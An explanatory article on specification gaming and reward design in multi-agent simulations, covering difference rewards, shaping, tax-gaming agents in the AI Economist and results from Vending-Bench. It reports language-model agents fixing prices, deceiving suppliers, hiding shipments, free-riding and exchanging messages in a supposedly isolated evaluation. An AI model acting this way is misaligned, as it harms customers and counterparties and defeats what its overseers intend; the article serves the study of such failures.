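# Specification gaming and incentive design in multi-agent simulations

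## What a designer specifies and what it means to game it

A multi-agent simulation is a computer program in which several agents act in a shared world. Researchers use these simulations to train game-playing systems and to run markets and small societies that would be hard to set up with people. The agents may be short programs that copy themselves and mutate, neural networks that learn by trial and error, or large language models that read a description of their situation and write down what to do next. A designer writes the rules, but the agents respond to the rules as the computer runs them, which can differ from what the designer had in mind. AI researchers call it specification gaming when an agent exploits this difference. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI laboratory DeepMind, defined it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification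 of an objective without achieving the intended outcome".

Their first example has a single agent, a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without stacking the blocks.

### Agents, environments and stochastic games

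An agent is a program that observes part of the simulated world and chooses actions. The environment is the program that holds the state of that world and works out what each action does to it. An agent's policy is the mapping from what it observes to what it does; for a language-model agent, that means the model together with its prompt and whatever memory it carries. An episode is one run from the start to the ending condition. At each step the environment also gives the agent a number, the reward, and the agent's return is the sum of these numbers over the episode, usually with later ones discounted:

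G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is five steps away counts for 5.9. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) describes the agent's goal as choosing the policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. That goal does not refer to what the designer wanted the rewards to stand for.

With several agents the usual formal object is the stochastic game, which *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces to the mathematician Lloyd Shapley in 1953. Most simulations need the version in which agents see only part of the world. *PettingZoo* (2020), the paper behind a library of training environments, gives its parts:

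- S, the set of all states the world can be in, and s₀, the state it starts from;
- N, the number of agents;
- Aᵢ, the actions open to agent i;
- P, the transition function, which takes the current state and the actions of all N agents and gives the probability of each possible next state;
- Rᵢ, the reward function of agent i, which turns the old state, everybody's actions and the new state into a number;
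- Ωᵢ, the observations agent i can receive, and Oᵢ, the rule that gives the probability of each one.

The transition function P depends on all agents' actions, so no agent alone controls what happens next. Each agent has its own reward function, and a designer can make these functions identical, opposed, or anything in between. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent can raise its expected return by changing only its own policy.

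The reward functions are the obvious part of a specification, and it is easy to treat them as the whole. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as well, and with several agents the designer has five things to settle:

- Reward: what each agent scores for, and whether the score belongs to one agent or to a group.
- Communication: who can send what to whom, and whether anything makes it true. Formally, a message is one agent's action that turns up in another agent's observation.
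- Identity: what counts as one agent. This fixes N, and it decides whether a copy of an agent inherits the original's account.
- Termination: what removes an agent or ends the episode, and so where the sum in the return stops.
- Physics and bookkeeping: the code that moves objects, counts money and records who did what, which makes up most of P.

Emergence World, a simulated society that ran for fifteen days under one set of rules, needed a decision on every one of them.

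The rules around a reward can change results substantially even when the reward stays the same. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) put four buyers and four sellers, all language-model agents, into a market where each could trade one unit per period. The buyers valued the unit at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and it cost the sellers 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best outcome is three trades with a total gain of 120 (70 + 45 + 5). The experiment varied only the rules of exchange. In a call market, where everyone submits a sealed offer and the program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks, the agents realised 88.6% of the possible gain. When the program paired them at random and let each side make one proposal, they realised 56.4%.

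Some of that loss comes from the pairing rule alone. If every agent had offered its true value or cost, random pairs would have produced 101.25 on average, or 84% of the maximum, because some pairs have nothing to gain from trading and others use up a partner who could have produced a larger gain in another pair. Most of the remaining shortfall must come from offers that failed to meet. The ranking of the models also changed with the rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash realised all of the gain in the call market and 35.2% in a continuous double auction, where agents arrive one at a time and accept or post standing offers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 realised 63.8% and 81.4%, respectively. No agent had to exploit a loophole to produce these differences. The exact percentages deserve little weight, since this was one small market with one set of values and ten runs per combination.

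### Gaming and what people confuse it with

The reward is one part of a specification that can go wrong. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, the designers wanted a fast finish and added a reward for hitting green blocks along the course. The agent went round in circles, hitting the same blocks again and again. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the problem to reward shaping, the practice of rewarding an agent for steps on the way to a goal. Shaping is safe when it is "potential-based", which means roughly that the reward for each step equals the change in some fixed measure of progress. Leaving discounting aside, a boat that returns to its starting point would then gain no net reward from shaping, whereas the green blocks gave the agent more reward on every lap.

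In another of their examples, a simulated robot that should have learned to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. In that case, the mistake was an assumption about the simulated physics. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish agents that game the training signal from agents that break constraints their developers thought unbreakable in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 such anecdotes. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested newer models in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* and found that every one gamed specifications at a non-negligible rate in most of eight settings.

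Surprising behaviour is not necessarily gaming. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line of the board. Players learn to make that move only on the third or fourth line, and some onlookers thought the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game. Its designers wanted a program that wins at Go and had specified winning, so the move satisfied both the specification and their intention. Krakovna and colleagues place Move 37 and the flipped block on a single spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to divide it. That seems right, because judging whether behaviour is gaming requires knowing what the designer wanted, and designers do not always write that down beforehand.

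An agent that has failed to learn, such as a boat that keeps hitting the harbour wall, also doesn't produce the result the designer intended, but it isn't gaming the specification, because its return is low too. The distinction matters because further training may fix a poor learner but tends to make a gaming agent better at gaming. Krakovna and colleagues note that a weaker algorithm may miss the loophole and so end up closer to what the designer intended.

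Several agents can also reach a bad outcome without any of them exploiting anything. Suppose two agents fish the same lake, and each earns 3 if both hold back. If one grabs while the other holds back, the grabber earns 4 and the other earns 1. If both grab, each earns 2. Each agent earns more by grabbing, whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to grab, and both earn less than if they had both held back. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) call any such outcome "conflict", where the agents' interests partly differ and another outcome would have left at least one of them better off and none worse off.

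The empty lake is not clearly gaming, because the agents' scores are poor too, whereas the flipped block came with a high score. The border is not sharp, since one could argue that a designer who wanted a healthy lake but rewarded catching fish wrote a bad specification, and that the agents gamed it. Collusion, by contrast, can count as gaming. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studied language-model firms that came to divide a market between them without being instructed to. If the designer wanted competition but rewarded profit, that fits the definition of gaming, whether or not any one agent planned it.

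Not every collapse of a shared resource is an equilibrium. *PAVE* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which weaker language models exhausted a shared resource within a few rounds, while the most capable models sustained it through reasoning alone. If more capable agents do better under the same rules, part of the collapse looks more like a failure to think ahead than an equilibrium.

### Why several agents make the problem harder

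For any one agent, the other agents are part of the environment. If their policies are fixed, averaging over their actions turns P into an ordinary transition function for that agent. Retraining one of the others, or replacing it with a different model, therefore gives the agent a new environment, even if the code stays the same. A designer who tests a specification with one agent, or with one set of partners, has tested it in only one of very many possible environments.

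*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) describes a small model in which each agent raises its own quantity and cannot see anyone else's. The agents' shared score equals the total up to a threshold and the negative of the total beyond it. If the threshold is 10 and every agent contributes 4, one agent scores 4, two score 8, and three score −12, even though each contributes an amount that would be safe for one agent alone.

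Hammond and colleagues also found that models can fail to coordinate even when each follows a good rule. They fine-tuned one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. When paired in 40 simulated scenes, the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 (77.5%). Two copies without this fine-tuning failed in 2. The researchers chose conventions that clash, so the 77.5% rate is not an estimate of how often such failures happen.

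*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) goes further and holds that single-agent safety tests cannot predict the effects of interaction. That claim is too strong for the threshold model, since anyone who knew the threshold could do the addition. It is more plausible where agents keep adapting to each other. Manheim argues that an agent must use a model of the world that is simpler than the world itself, and that the other agents, who are also modelling that agent, are the hardest part to simplify. His example is poker. Two-player Texas Hold'em has about 2.8 trillion possible deals before anyone bets, and a third player multiplies that roughly a thousandfold. The betting, where players read and mislead each other, is even harder to model.

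Manheim sorts the resulting failures into five categories:

- Accidental steering: several agents together push a system somewhere that at least one of them did not anticipate. Two simple pricing programs on Amazon, each reacting to the other, drove a biology book to tens of millions of dollars.
- Coordination failure: agents with compatible goals get in each other's way. Research groups that all want progress spend so much effort competing for grants that less research gets done.
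- Adversarial misalignment: an opponent exploits the gaps in a victim's model of the world. A chess program learns which openings its rival plays worst and steers towards them. (The body of the paper labels this category "adversarial optimization".)
- Input spoofing and filtering: an opponent feeds the victim false evidence or hides true evidence, as when a seller posts fake reviews to a rating system.
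- Goal co-option, or direct hacking: an opponent gets control of the machinery the victim runs on and, for instance, rewrites its reward function.

Manheim defines a failure as behaviour that harms the agent's own outcome because of what others do. Profitable collusion harms none of the colluders, so his definition excludes it. Hammond and colleagues treat collusion as one of three main failure modes. The others are conflict and miscoordination, their term for agents that share a goal but fail to cooperate. They also doubt that over-optimisation, the common theme of Manheim's list, accounts for every multi-agent risk.

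### Stated, sanctioned and enforced rules

Suppose a designer wants agents to stay out of a room in a simulated building, and the room contains a prize worth 5 points. The designer can add a stated rule by writing "do not enter the room" into the agents' instructions. The rule changes what the agents observe but does not change P or any Rᵢ, so an agent that enters the room still collects the prize.

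The designer can instead attach a fine to breaking the rule, which makes it a sanctioned rule that works through the reward. With a fine of 20 and a one-in-five chance of detection, the expected fine is 4, and an agent that maximises its return enters. At a one-in-two chance, the expected fine is 10, and the agent stays out. The designer can also lock the door, which makes it an enforced rule that works through the transition function, so the action "enter" leaves the agent where it was.

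Agents can get around each kind of rule in a different way. An agent can ignore a written instruction to stay out. It can avoid a fine by entering when nobody is looking or by sending another agent. A lock blocks only one action and may leave another way in, as when hide-and-seek agents got over walls by riding on boxes.

The terms used in the older literature on norms in multi-agent systems can mislead readers. *Governing Governance* (2017) calls hard constraints "regimentation" and uses "enforcement" only for fines. It gives two drawbacks of regimentation: some constraints are impossible to build in, and hard constraints allow no exceptions, such as for a driver who has to speed in an emergency. Fines, however, "bite only insofar as agents value what the institution controls", according to *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026). This limitation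 is important for language-model agents. A fine changes the policy of an agent that learns from its rewards, but a model that does not learn during the run may receive the fine only as another line of text to weigh with the rest of its prompt.

The evidence is mixed on which of the three works best. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that sanctions sharply reduced collusion, while a written ban did not reliably reduce it. But in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026), agents under a detailed written constitution broke fewer rules than agents under a local guard in code.

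One can also mistake a rule that agents choose whether to follow for one that code enforces. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), language-model agents played a public goods game, in which players pay into a common pot, and debated rules for themselves. One rule required every player to contribute at least 1% of their wealth each round, with "automatic" enforcement, but no code enforced it. The agents read the rule and decided whether to comply.

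## How rewards are divided among agents

In a simulation with several agents, the designer must decide which results count towards each agent's reward. Under individual reward, each agent's reward depends only on its own result. Under team reward, every agent receives the whole group's result as its reward. Researchers usually write this shared reward as G and call it the world utility.

### Individual reward and crowding

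Suppose ten agents can each enter a fishing ground or stay out. When N agents enter, each earns 10 − N, and those that stay out earn nothing. The group earns G = N(10 − N) in total.

An agent with individual reward enters whenever it expects to earn more than zero. The ninth agent to enter still earns 1, but the tenth would earn 0, so entry stops at N = 9 and the group earns 9 in total. If only five had entered, each would have earned 5 and the group 25. Every new entrant lowers the earnings of each agent already inside by 1, but its own reward doesn't include that loss.

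Giving self-interested agents another option can make them all worse off. Suppose ten agents drive between two towns by either of two routes. Each route has a narrow road, which takes as many minutes as it has drivers, and a wide road, which always takes 12 minutes. One route starts with its narrow road and the other ends with it. The agents split evenly, so a trip takes 5 + 12 = 17 minutes. The designer then adds an instant shortcut from the end of the first narrow road to the start of the second. A narrow road takes at most 10 minutes, which is still faster than a wide one, so every agent now drives both narrow roads and a trip takes 10 + 10 = 20 minutes. This is Braess' paradox, which David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer applied to computer networks in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011).

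### Team reward and lazy agents

If all ten fishing agents receive the team reward G, entering would lower the sixth agent's reward from 25 to 24, so it stays out. Team reward therefore removes the gain from crowding, but an agent can learn very little from it about the effect of its own actions.

Suppose 100 agents each toss a coin to decide whether to work, and every agent receives the same team reward G, the number that work. One agent's choice changes G by 1, while the choices of the other 99 make G vary with a standard deviation of about 5. The agent would need about 200 episodes each of working and idling before the difference in average reward was twice its standard error. Wolpert and Tumer call this poor "learnability" in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, and it is one of their reasons for thinking that team reward is often a poor choice.

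A lazy agent, or free rider, collects the team's reward while contributing little. Sometimes an agent earns more by being lazy. If working lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and adds 5 to a shared reward that ten agents split equally, the worker gets back only 0.5, although the group gains 4. But lazy agents also appear when working doesn't lower their reward. An agent that does nothing while its partner solves the task still receives the full reward, and the learning algorithm then makes doing nothing more likely.

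Free-riding under shared reward has reappeared now that developers train teams of language models by reinforcement learning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists it among five recurring failures.

In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied ReMA, a system in which two agents take turns on a mathematics problem. A "meta-thinking" agent plans and checks progress, and a "reasoning" agent does the calculations. Both agents use the same language model with different system prompts. Training gives every turn of both agents the same credit, based on the final outcome. After training, the reasoning agent often left its turn blank, or summarised or copied what its partner had written.

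To measure how lazy each agent was, the researchers blocked the model's attention to one turn and recorded how much its predictions for the next turn changed. If the predictions didn't change, the blocked turn had no influence. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the meta-thinking agent came to dominate.

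The effect on results is harder to judge. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the untrained pair scored 75.0% and the trained pair 74.4%, a difference of three problems. A prompt that discouraged trivial answers raised the score to 75.6%. The comparison with a single agent is more informative. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the trained pair averaged 51.97 over seven benchmarks, while the same model trained without a partner averaged 55.08. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the gap was smaller, 57.24 against 58.05.

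Zhang and colleagues attribute the blank and copied turns to both shared reward and ReMA's training formula, which divides the weight of each turn by the number of turns in the conversation. If one conversation reaches the right answer in two turns and another in four, each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the short one and 1/4 in the long one. Other things equal, training pushes the model twice as hard towards the short one. Early in training, conversations with blank or copied turns were shorter, so training favoured them.

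They add that short conversations also score better when both answers are wrong, because their penalty is smaller. This looks like a mistake, since dividing by a smaller T makes the penalty larger. The explanation seems to work only for conversations that end well.

Removing the division by T helped but did not solve the problem. The researchers therefore added a reward for influence, which compares the probability of the next turn with and without the agent's own turn in the history. They also let the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again, and rewarded it when this made a right answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score rose to 58.43, above the single agent's. When they removed only the influence reward, the score on AMC23, a competition set of just 40 problems, fell from 62.5 to 52.5, a difference of four problems. Rewarding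 influence also risks rewarding turns that mislead the other agent, and only the reward for correct answers discourages this.

### The difference reward

Wolpert and Tumer had a more general remedy, which was to reward each agent for the difference it makes to the group:

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z without i)

Here z stands for what all the agents do, and the second term is what the group would have earned without agent i. This reward is called the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees the world as it would be if he "had never existed".

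The formula works because agent i's own action does not appear in the second term. Suppose the agent switches from action a to action b while the others carry on as before. The second term is the same in both cases and cancels:

Dᵢ(b) − Dᵢ(a) = G(b) − G(a)

The switch therefore raises the agent's reward exactly when it raises the group's. The same holds if the designer subtracts any other quantity that agent i cannot affect. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* gives this general form. Team reward, where the designer subtracts zero, gives the same incentives as the difference reward but leaves in all the variation that other agents cause. In the example with 100 coin-tossing agents, the difference reward is 1 for working and 0 for idling whatever the others do, so an agent can learn the effect of its choice from one episode of each.

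In the fishing ground, the difference reward of the N-th entrant is

N(10 − N) − (N − 1)(11 − N) = 11 − 2N

| Entrants N | Each entrant earns | Group total G | Difference reward of the N-th entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | −1 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | −7 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | −9 |

The fifth agent gains 1 by entering and the sixth would lose 1, so entry stops at five, where G is highest. The Nth entrant's reward, 11 − 2N, equals its own earnings, 10 − N, minus the 1 that it takes from each of the N − 1 others. In effect, the designer deducts the harm each entrant does to the others from its reward.

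Difference rewards need not add up to G. With five entrants, each receives 1, for a total of 5, while the group earns 25. This doesn't matter when rewards are only numbers in a training program, but in a simulated economy with a fixed stock of money, the designer has to decide where the other 20 go.

Under difference rewards, the best joint behaviour is always a Nash equilibrium, but agents can also settle into a worse one. Suppose a gate opens only if two agents push it together, and the team reward G is 10 if both push, −1 if one pushes alone, and 0 if neither does. When both are idle, an agent that starts pushing gets −1, so both stay idle.

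To use the method, a designer must work out what would have happened without the agent. In the fishing ground, this takes one subtraction. In more complicated worlds, Wolpert and Tumer's definition sets everything the agent affected to a fixed value, usually zero, and leaves the rest of the record unchanged. The designer needs to know what the agent affected, but need not simulate how the others would have behaved without it. A variant called the aristocrat utility subtracts the average result over the actions the agent might have taken. According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, this variant is easier to learn from but harder to compute.

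Both versions would be difficult to apply to a society of language-model agents, where one remark on the first day may have influenced everything that came later. Rerunning the simulation without a given agent takes a lot of compute, and because the models' output varies from run to run, one rerun would not be enough to determine that agent's contribution.

The designer also needs the right G. Suppose each boat in the fishing ground does 4 units of damage that G leaves out. The true value is then N(6 − N), which peaks at 9 when N = 3. Agents with the difference reward still stop at five boats, where the true value is only 5. Self-interested agents do much worse, reaching −27 at N = 9.

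An omission in the other direction reverses the ranking. If each boat brings an outside benefit of 8 that G leaves out, the true value is N(18 − N), which is highest at N = 9. Self-interested agents reach that point and produce 81, while agents trained on the difference reward maximize the incomplete G, so they stop at five boats and produce 65.

### Potential-based shaping

All of these rewards may arrive only at the end of a long episode, and designers often add smaller rewards along the way. In the boat race described earlier, these turned into a reward for going in circles. The computer scientists Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid that. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which says roughly how promising the state is. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

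F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor from the definition of return. Suppose a boat passes through states with potentials 0, 10 and 20 and then comes back to the start. Without discounting (γ = 1), it receives +10, +10 and −20, so the lap earns nothing. With γ = 0.9 the three rewards are 9, 8 and −20. Discounted to the start of the lap, they are worth 9 + 7.2 − 16.2, which is again zero.

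The same cancellation happens on any path. Over an episode of T steps, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, shaping adds only −Φ(s₀) to an episode's return. The agent's policy does not affect this number, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and preserves the ranking of policies. If final states keep a positive potential, an agent can gain by ending the episode in a high-potential state without completing the task.

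In 2011, Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the single-agent result on potential-based reward shaping to several agents. If the other agents' policies are fixed, shaping changes an agent's return by the same constant whatever policy it follows. An agent that could not gain by changing its policy before shaping therefore still cannot, so the Nash equilibria stay the same. But they also showed that shaping can change which equilibrium the agents reach, because it affects what they try while learning.

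In a stag hunt, two agents can hunt a stag together for a reward of 4 each, or hunt hares separately for 3 each. An agent that goes after the stag alone gets 0. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt the stag, and also for both to hunt hares. Early in training, when each agent picks at random, hunting the stag yields 2 on average and hunting hares yields 3, so the agents will probably settle on hares. A shaping potential that is higher near the stag draws them both there early on, where they can learn that hunting it together yields 4. A badly chosen potential could draw them away from the stag instead.

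No choice of potential can therefore prevent crowding in the fishing ground, because nine entrants is an equilibrium under individual reward and remains one after shaping. The difference reward prevents crowding because it changes the equilibria.

Developers of language-model teams also use extra rewards, though not always in this form. The survey of language-model training describes the reward for the agent that coordinates others in the Kimi K2.5 system:

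r = r_perf + λ₁r_parallel + λ₂r_finish

The first term rewards the task's outcome, and the other two add rewards for how the coordinator organises the work. The developers reduce λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training, so that eventually only the outcome counts. This stops the agent from collecting the extra rewards forever, but it lacks the guarantee that a potential provides, and habits learned early may persist. Two other training methods in the survey, MATPO and Agent Lightning, make the reward for using a tool depend on whether the task later succeeds, so an agent earns little from successful but useless calls.

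### The AI Economist

In *The AI Economist* (2021), Stephan Zheng and colleagues let a separate learning program, rather than the designer, adjust the agents' rewards by setting taxes. Their simulated world, Gather-Trade-Build, is a grid on which agents collect stone and wood, trade them, and build houses for coins. The agents differ in building skill, so some earn much more from a house than others. An episode lasts ten tax years, and the researchers ran the simulation with four agents and with ten.

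On the lower level of the system, each agent learns to get the most out of its income and effort under the current taxes. On the upper level, a planner learns which tax rates produce the best result for the society. The researchers tried two definitions of "best". One was utilitarian social welfare, the sum of the agents' well-being. The other was equality multiplied by productivity, where equality is 1 if all agents hold the same amount and 0 if one agent holds everything. Under the second definition, the planner can trade productivity for equality, so a society that halves its output while doubling its equality score from 0.4 to 0.8 gets the same overall score.

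The planner and the agents keep changing each other's environment, which makes training unstable. A later paper, *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024), describes two measures that Zheng and colleagues took against this. They introduced the difficulties in stages and used a regularisation term that favours varied behaviour, so that neither side settled on a strategy too early. The same paper notes that the planner sees what each agent owns but not how skilled it is. The planner therefore has to tax income, and agents can choose when to earn it.

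In a simplified one-step economy, the planner's tax schedule closely matched the one from economist Emmanuel Saez's formula, and the difference in welfare was not statistically significant. In the full simulation, the planner did significantly better than the comparison schedules on both measures. In an earlier version of the work, from 2020, the planner improved equality times productivity by 16% over the Saez schedule. The researchers tested the planner's tax rates in the same simulation where it learned them, so we can't infer from that figure how such taxes would do in a real economy.

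The agents also learned to game the taxes by shifting income between years. Whether that pays depends on the shape of the tax schedule. Suppose the rate is 40% on income up to 50 and 10% on anything above, and an agent can earn 100 over two years:

- Earning 50 in each year, it pays 20 twice, 40 in all.
- Earning nothing in the first year and 100 in the second, it pays 20 on the first 50 and 5 on the rest, 25 in all.

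If the tax rate is 40% on the first 50 coins earned in a year and 10% above that, an agent that earns 50 coins in each of two years pays 20 twice, or 40. If it earns all 100 in one year, for instance by storing wood and stone and then building several houses at once, it pays 20 + 5 = 25 and saves 15. If the rates are reversed, the agent pays 5 twice, or 10, on even earnings and 5 + 20 = 25 on bunched earnings, so bunching loses 15. At a flat rate, timing makes no difference. Bunching lowers an agent's tax only where the marginal rate (the rate on the next coin earned) falls as income rises.

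The agents exploited the tax code's separate treatment of each year, without breaking a rule or finding a bug. A tax on average income over both years would remove the gain, since it would charge 40 in either case. A planner that learns alongside the agents is partly protected because it trains on incomes that already include the gaming. Someone who calculated the rates in advance from the agents' earlier, honest incomes would expect 40 and collect 25.

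### Vending-Bench Arena

The agents in the AI Economist learn from their rewards over many episodes, whereas a language-model agent usually reads about its reward in the prompt. *Vending-Bench 2*, from the AI evaluation company Andon Labs, tests such an agent by giving it $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco to run for one year. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and pays $2 a day for the location. In the prompt, Andon Labs instructs it to maximise profits and its bank balance, and states that it will be "judged solely on" its bank account balance at the end of the year.

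In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They may cooperate and trade, but "all scoring is individual", so they have reason both to agree on prices and to break the agreement. Suppose two agents sell bottles of water that cost them $1 each, and 20 customers a day each buy one bottle from the cheaper agent, or split evenly if the prices match. If both agents charge $3, each earns $20 a day. If one drops its price to $2.50, it gets all the customers and earns $30, while the other earns nothing. If both charge $2.50, each earns $15.

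Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in the Arena in early 2026. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reported that the price of bottled water rose to $3 and that the model congratulated itself on its "pricing coordination". In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than earlier models did. The next month, Claude Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and was the only one to propose fixing prices, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

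Agents sometimes broke such agreements. In a test reported by the trade magazine Vending Times in August, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke two, and the third model, Kimi K3, broke one.

Team reward would probably make the cartels worse. If Andon Labs scored the agents on their combined balance, charging $3 for water would be the best policy in the example, and no agent would gain by undercutting. A difference reward based on the combined balance would have the same effect. The high price hurts customers, but neither score counts their losses. The published prompt sets profit as the goal and doesn't mention fair competition, so an agent that fixes prices follows it quite closely. Andon Labs still reports price-fixing as a fault in the models.

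The most recent results come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (24 September 2026). The three models played four Arena games against each other, and none colluded. Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games, but Opus 5.5 considered collusion and rejected it about thirty times. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games.

| Model | Average balance alone (six runs) | Average balance in the Arena (four games) |
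|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |

Both generations of Claude were scored individually, so the scoring cannot explain why they behaved differently. Differences in training are the most likely cause, though the newer model also faced different opponents, and four games is a small sample. When agents are trained from scratch in a simulation, their behaviour can often be worked out from the rewards, as with the fishing ground. This is harder with language models, because one model can form a cartel and its successor refuse to, even under the same reward.

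Andon Labs found that all three models deceived suppliers even though they refused to collude, and much of this deception happened when a model was running its business alone. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments. A lower purchase price raises the final balance even if the agent lied to get it, because the score includes no penalty for lying.

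## Rules on what agents may communicate

The models in Vending-Bench Arena could agree on a price for water and then undercut it, because the rules let them talk but did not enforce their agreements. Andon Labs could instead have banned messages between competitors, allowed only messages about prices, or written code to carry out every agreement. Each of these rules would have changed the agents' incentives, even with the same scoring.

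The designer decides who receives a message, how long it may be, what the sender gives up to send it, which words or symbols it may contain, whether outsiders can read it, and whether the program checks it against the facts. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) varies some of these rules in a simulation where twenty language-model agents share a limited resource on a network, each with about five neighbours. The experimenters turn four features on or off: information about neighbours, declarations of future plans, deception, and a memory of reputations. They ran each combination only once, so a difference between two combinations could be due to chance.

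### Who hears whom, and how much

A channel can change behaviour even if nobody uses it to lie. The language-model agents in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) control different resources and do each other favours that bypass the workflow their designer intended. When all of them could read a shared channel, the favour rate was 86%. Without the channel, the rate fell to 20% and agents stopped volunteering favours. The experimenters also tried a stated rule that requests must go through an administrator. Requesting agents obeyed it, but resource owners still saw requests in the shared channel and acted on them.

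A channel is harder to close when the designer doesn't know about it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents in an evaluation had exchanged messages.

A message's length and vocabulary limit how much it can convey. With 11 symbols and six positions, an agent can choose among 11⁶ = 1,771,561 full-length messages. Whether that is enough depends on what the agent has to report. Three symbols are enough to report three private whole numbers from 0 to 10, with one symbol for each number. A designer can also deduct reward for each message, so that agents send only messages that gain them more than the penalty.

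*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) distinguishes three requirements for communication to work. The message format must preserve the information that the joint decision needs, the sender must pick out the relevant part, and the receiver must use it correctly. Longer messages help only with the first requirement. A receiver may also have good reason to ignore a message if the sender would gain by misleading it.

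### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it does not directly affect anyone's payoff, it does not commit the sender to anything, and it need not be true. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much such messages can convey when a better-informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects both. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only a range in which its information lies.

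For example, one agent farms a field and another controls a reservoir. The field needs between 0 and 100 litres of water, with every amount equally likely, and only the farmer knows how much. The reservoir agent wants to send exactly what the field needs, but the farmer wants 10 litres more. Each agent's loss is the square of the difference between the amount sent and the amount it wanted.

Exact reports don't work here. If the reservoir agent believed them, a farmer that needed 40 litres would report 50. The reservoir agent would learn to subtract 10, the farmer would then add 20, and so on. But the farmer can report honestly if it has only two messages, "low" for a need below 30 litres and "high" for a need above 30. The reservoir agent then sends the midpoint of the reported range, which is 15 or 65 litres. A farmer that needs exactly 30 litres wants 40, which is 25 litres from either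 amount. A farmer that needs less prefers 15 and one that needs more prefers 65, so neither has a reason to lie.

To find the cutoff in general, put the amounts on a scale from 0 to 1 and let b be the gap between what the two agents want. At the cutoff a, the sender's favourite amount, a + b, must lie halfway between the receiver's two responses, a/2 and (1 + a)/2:

a + b = ½ [a/2 + (1 + a)/2], so a = ½ − 2b

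With b = 0.1 the cutoff is 0.3, as above. At b = 0.25 it reaches zero, the "low" range disappears, and no message can inform the receiver. A smaller b allows more words. An equilibrium with N words, one for each range, requires 2N(N − 1)b < 1, which allows at most three words for b = 0.05 and seven for b = 0.01. Another equilibrium always exists in which the receiver ignores every message, so the sender gains nothing by making messages informative. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in the original proof that the informative equilibria exist and gives a correct proof of the theorem.

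In experiments reviewed in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), human senders revealed more than the theory predicts. Agents trained from scratch seem to follow the theory more closely. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) cites simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which reinforcement-learning agents' messages tended to carry less information as the gap between the agents' interests grew.

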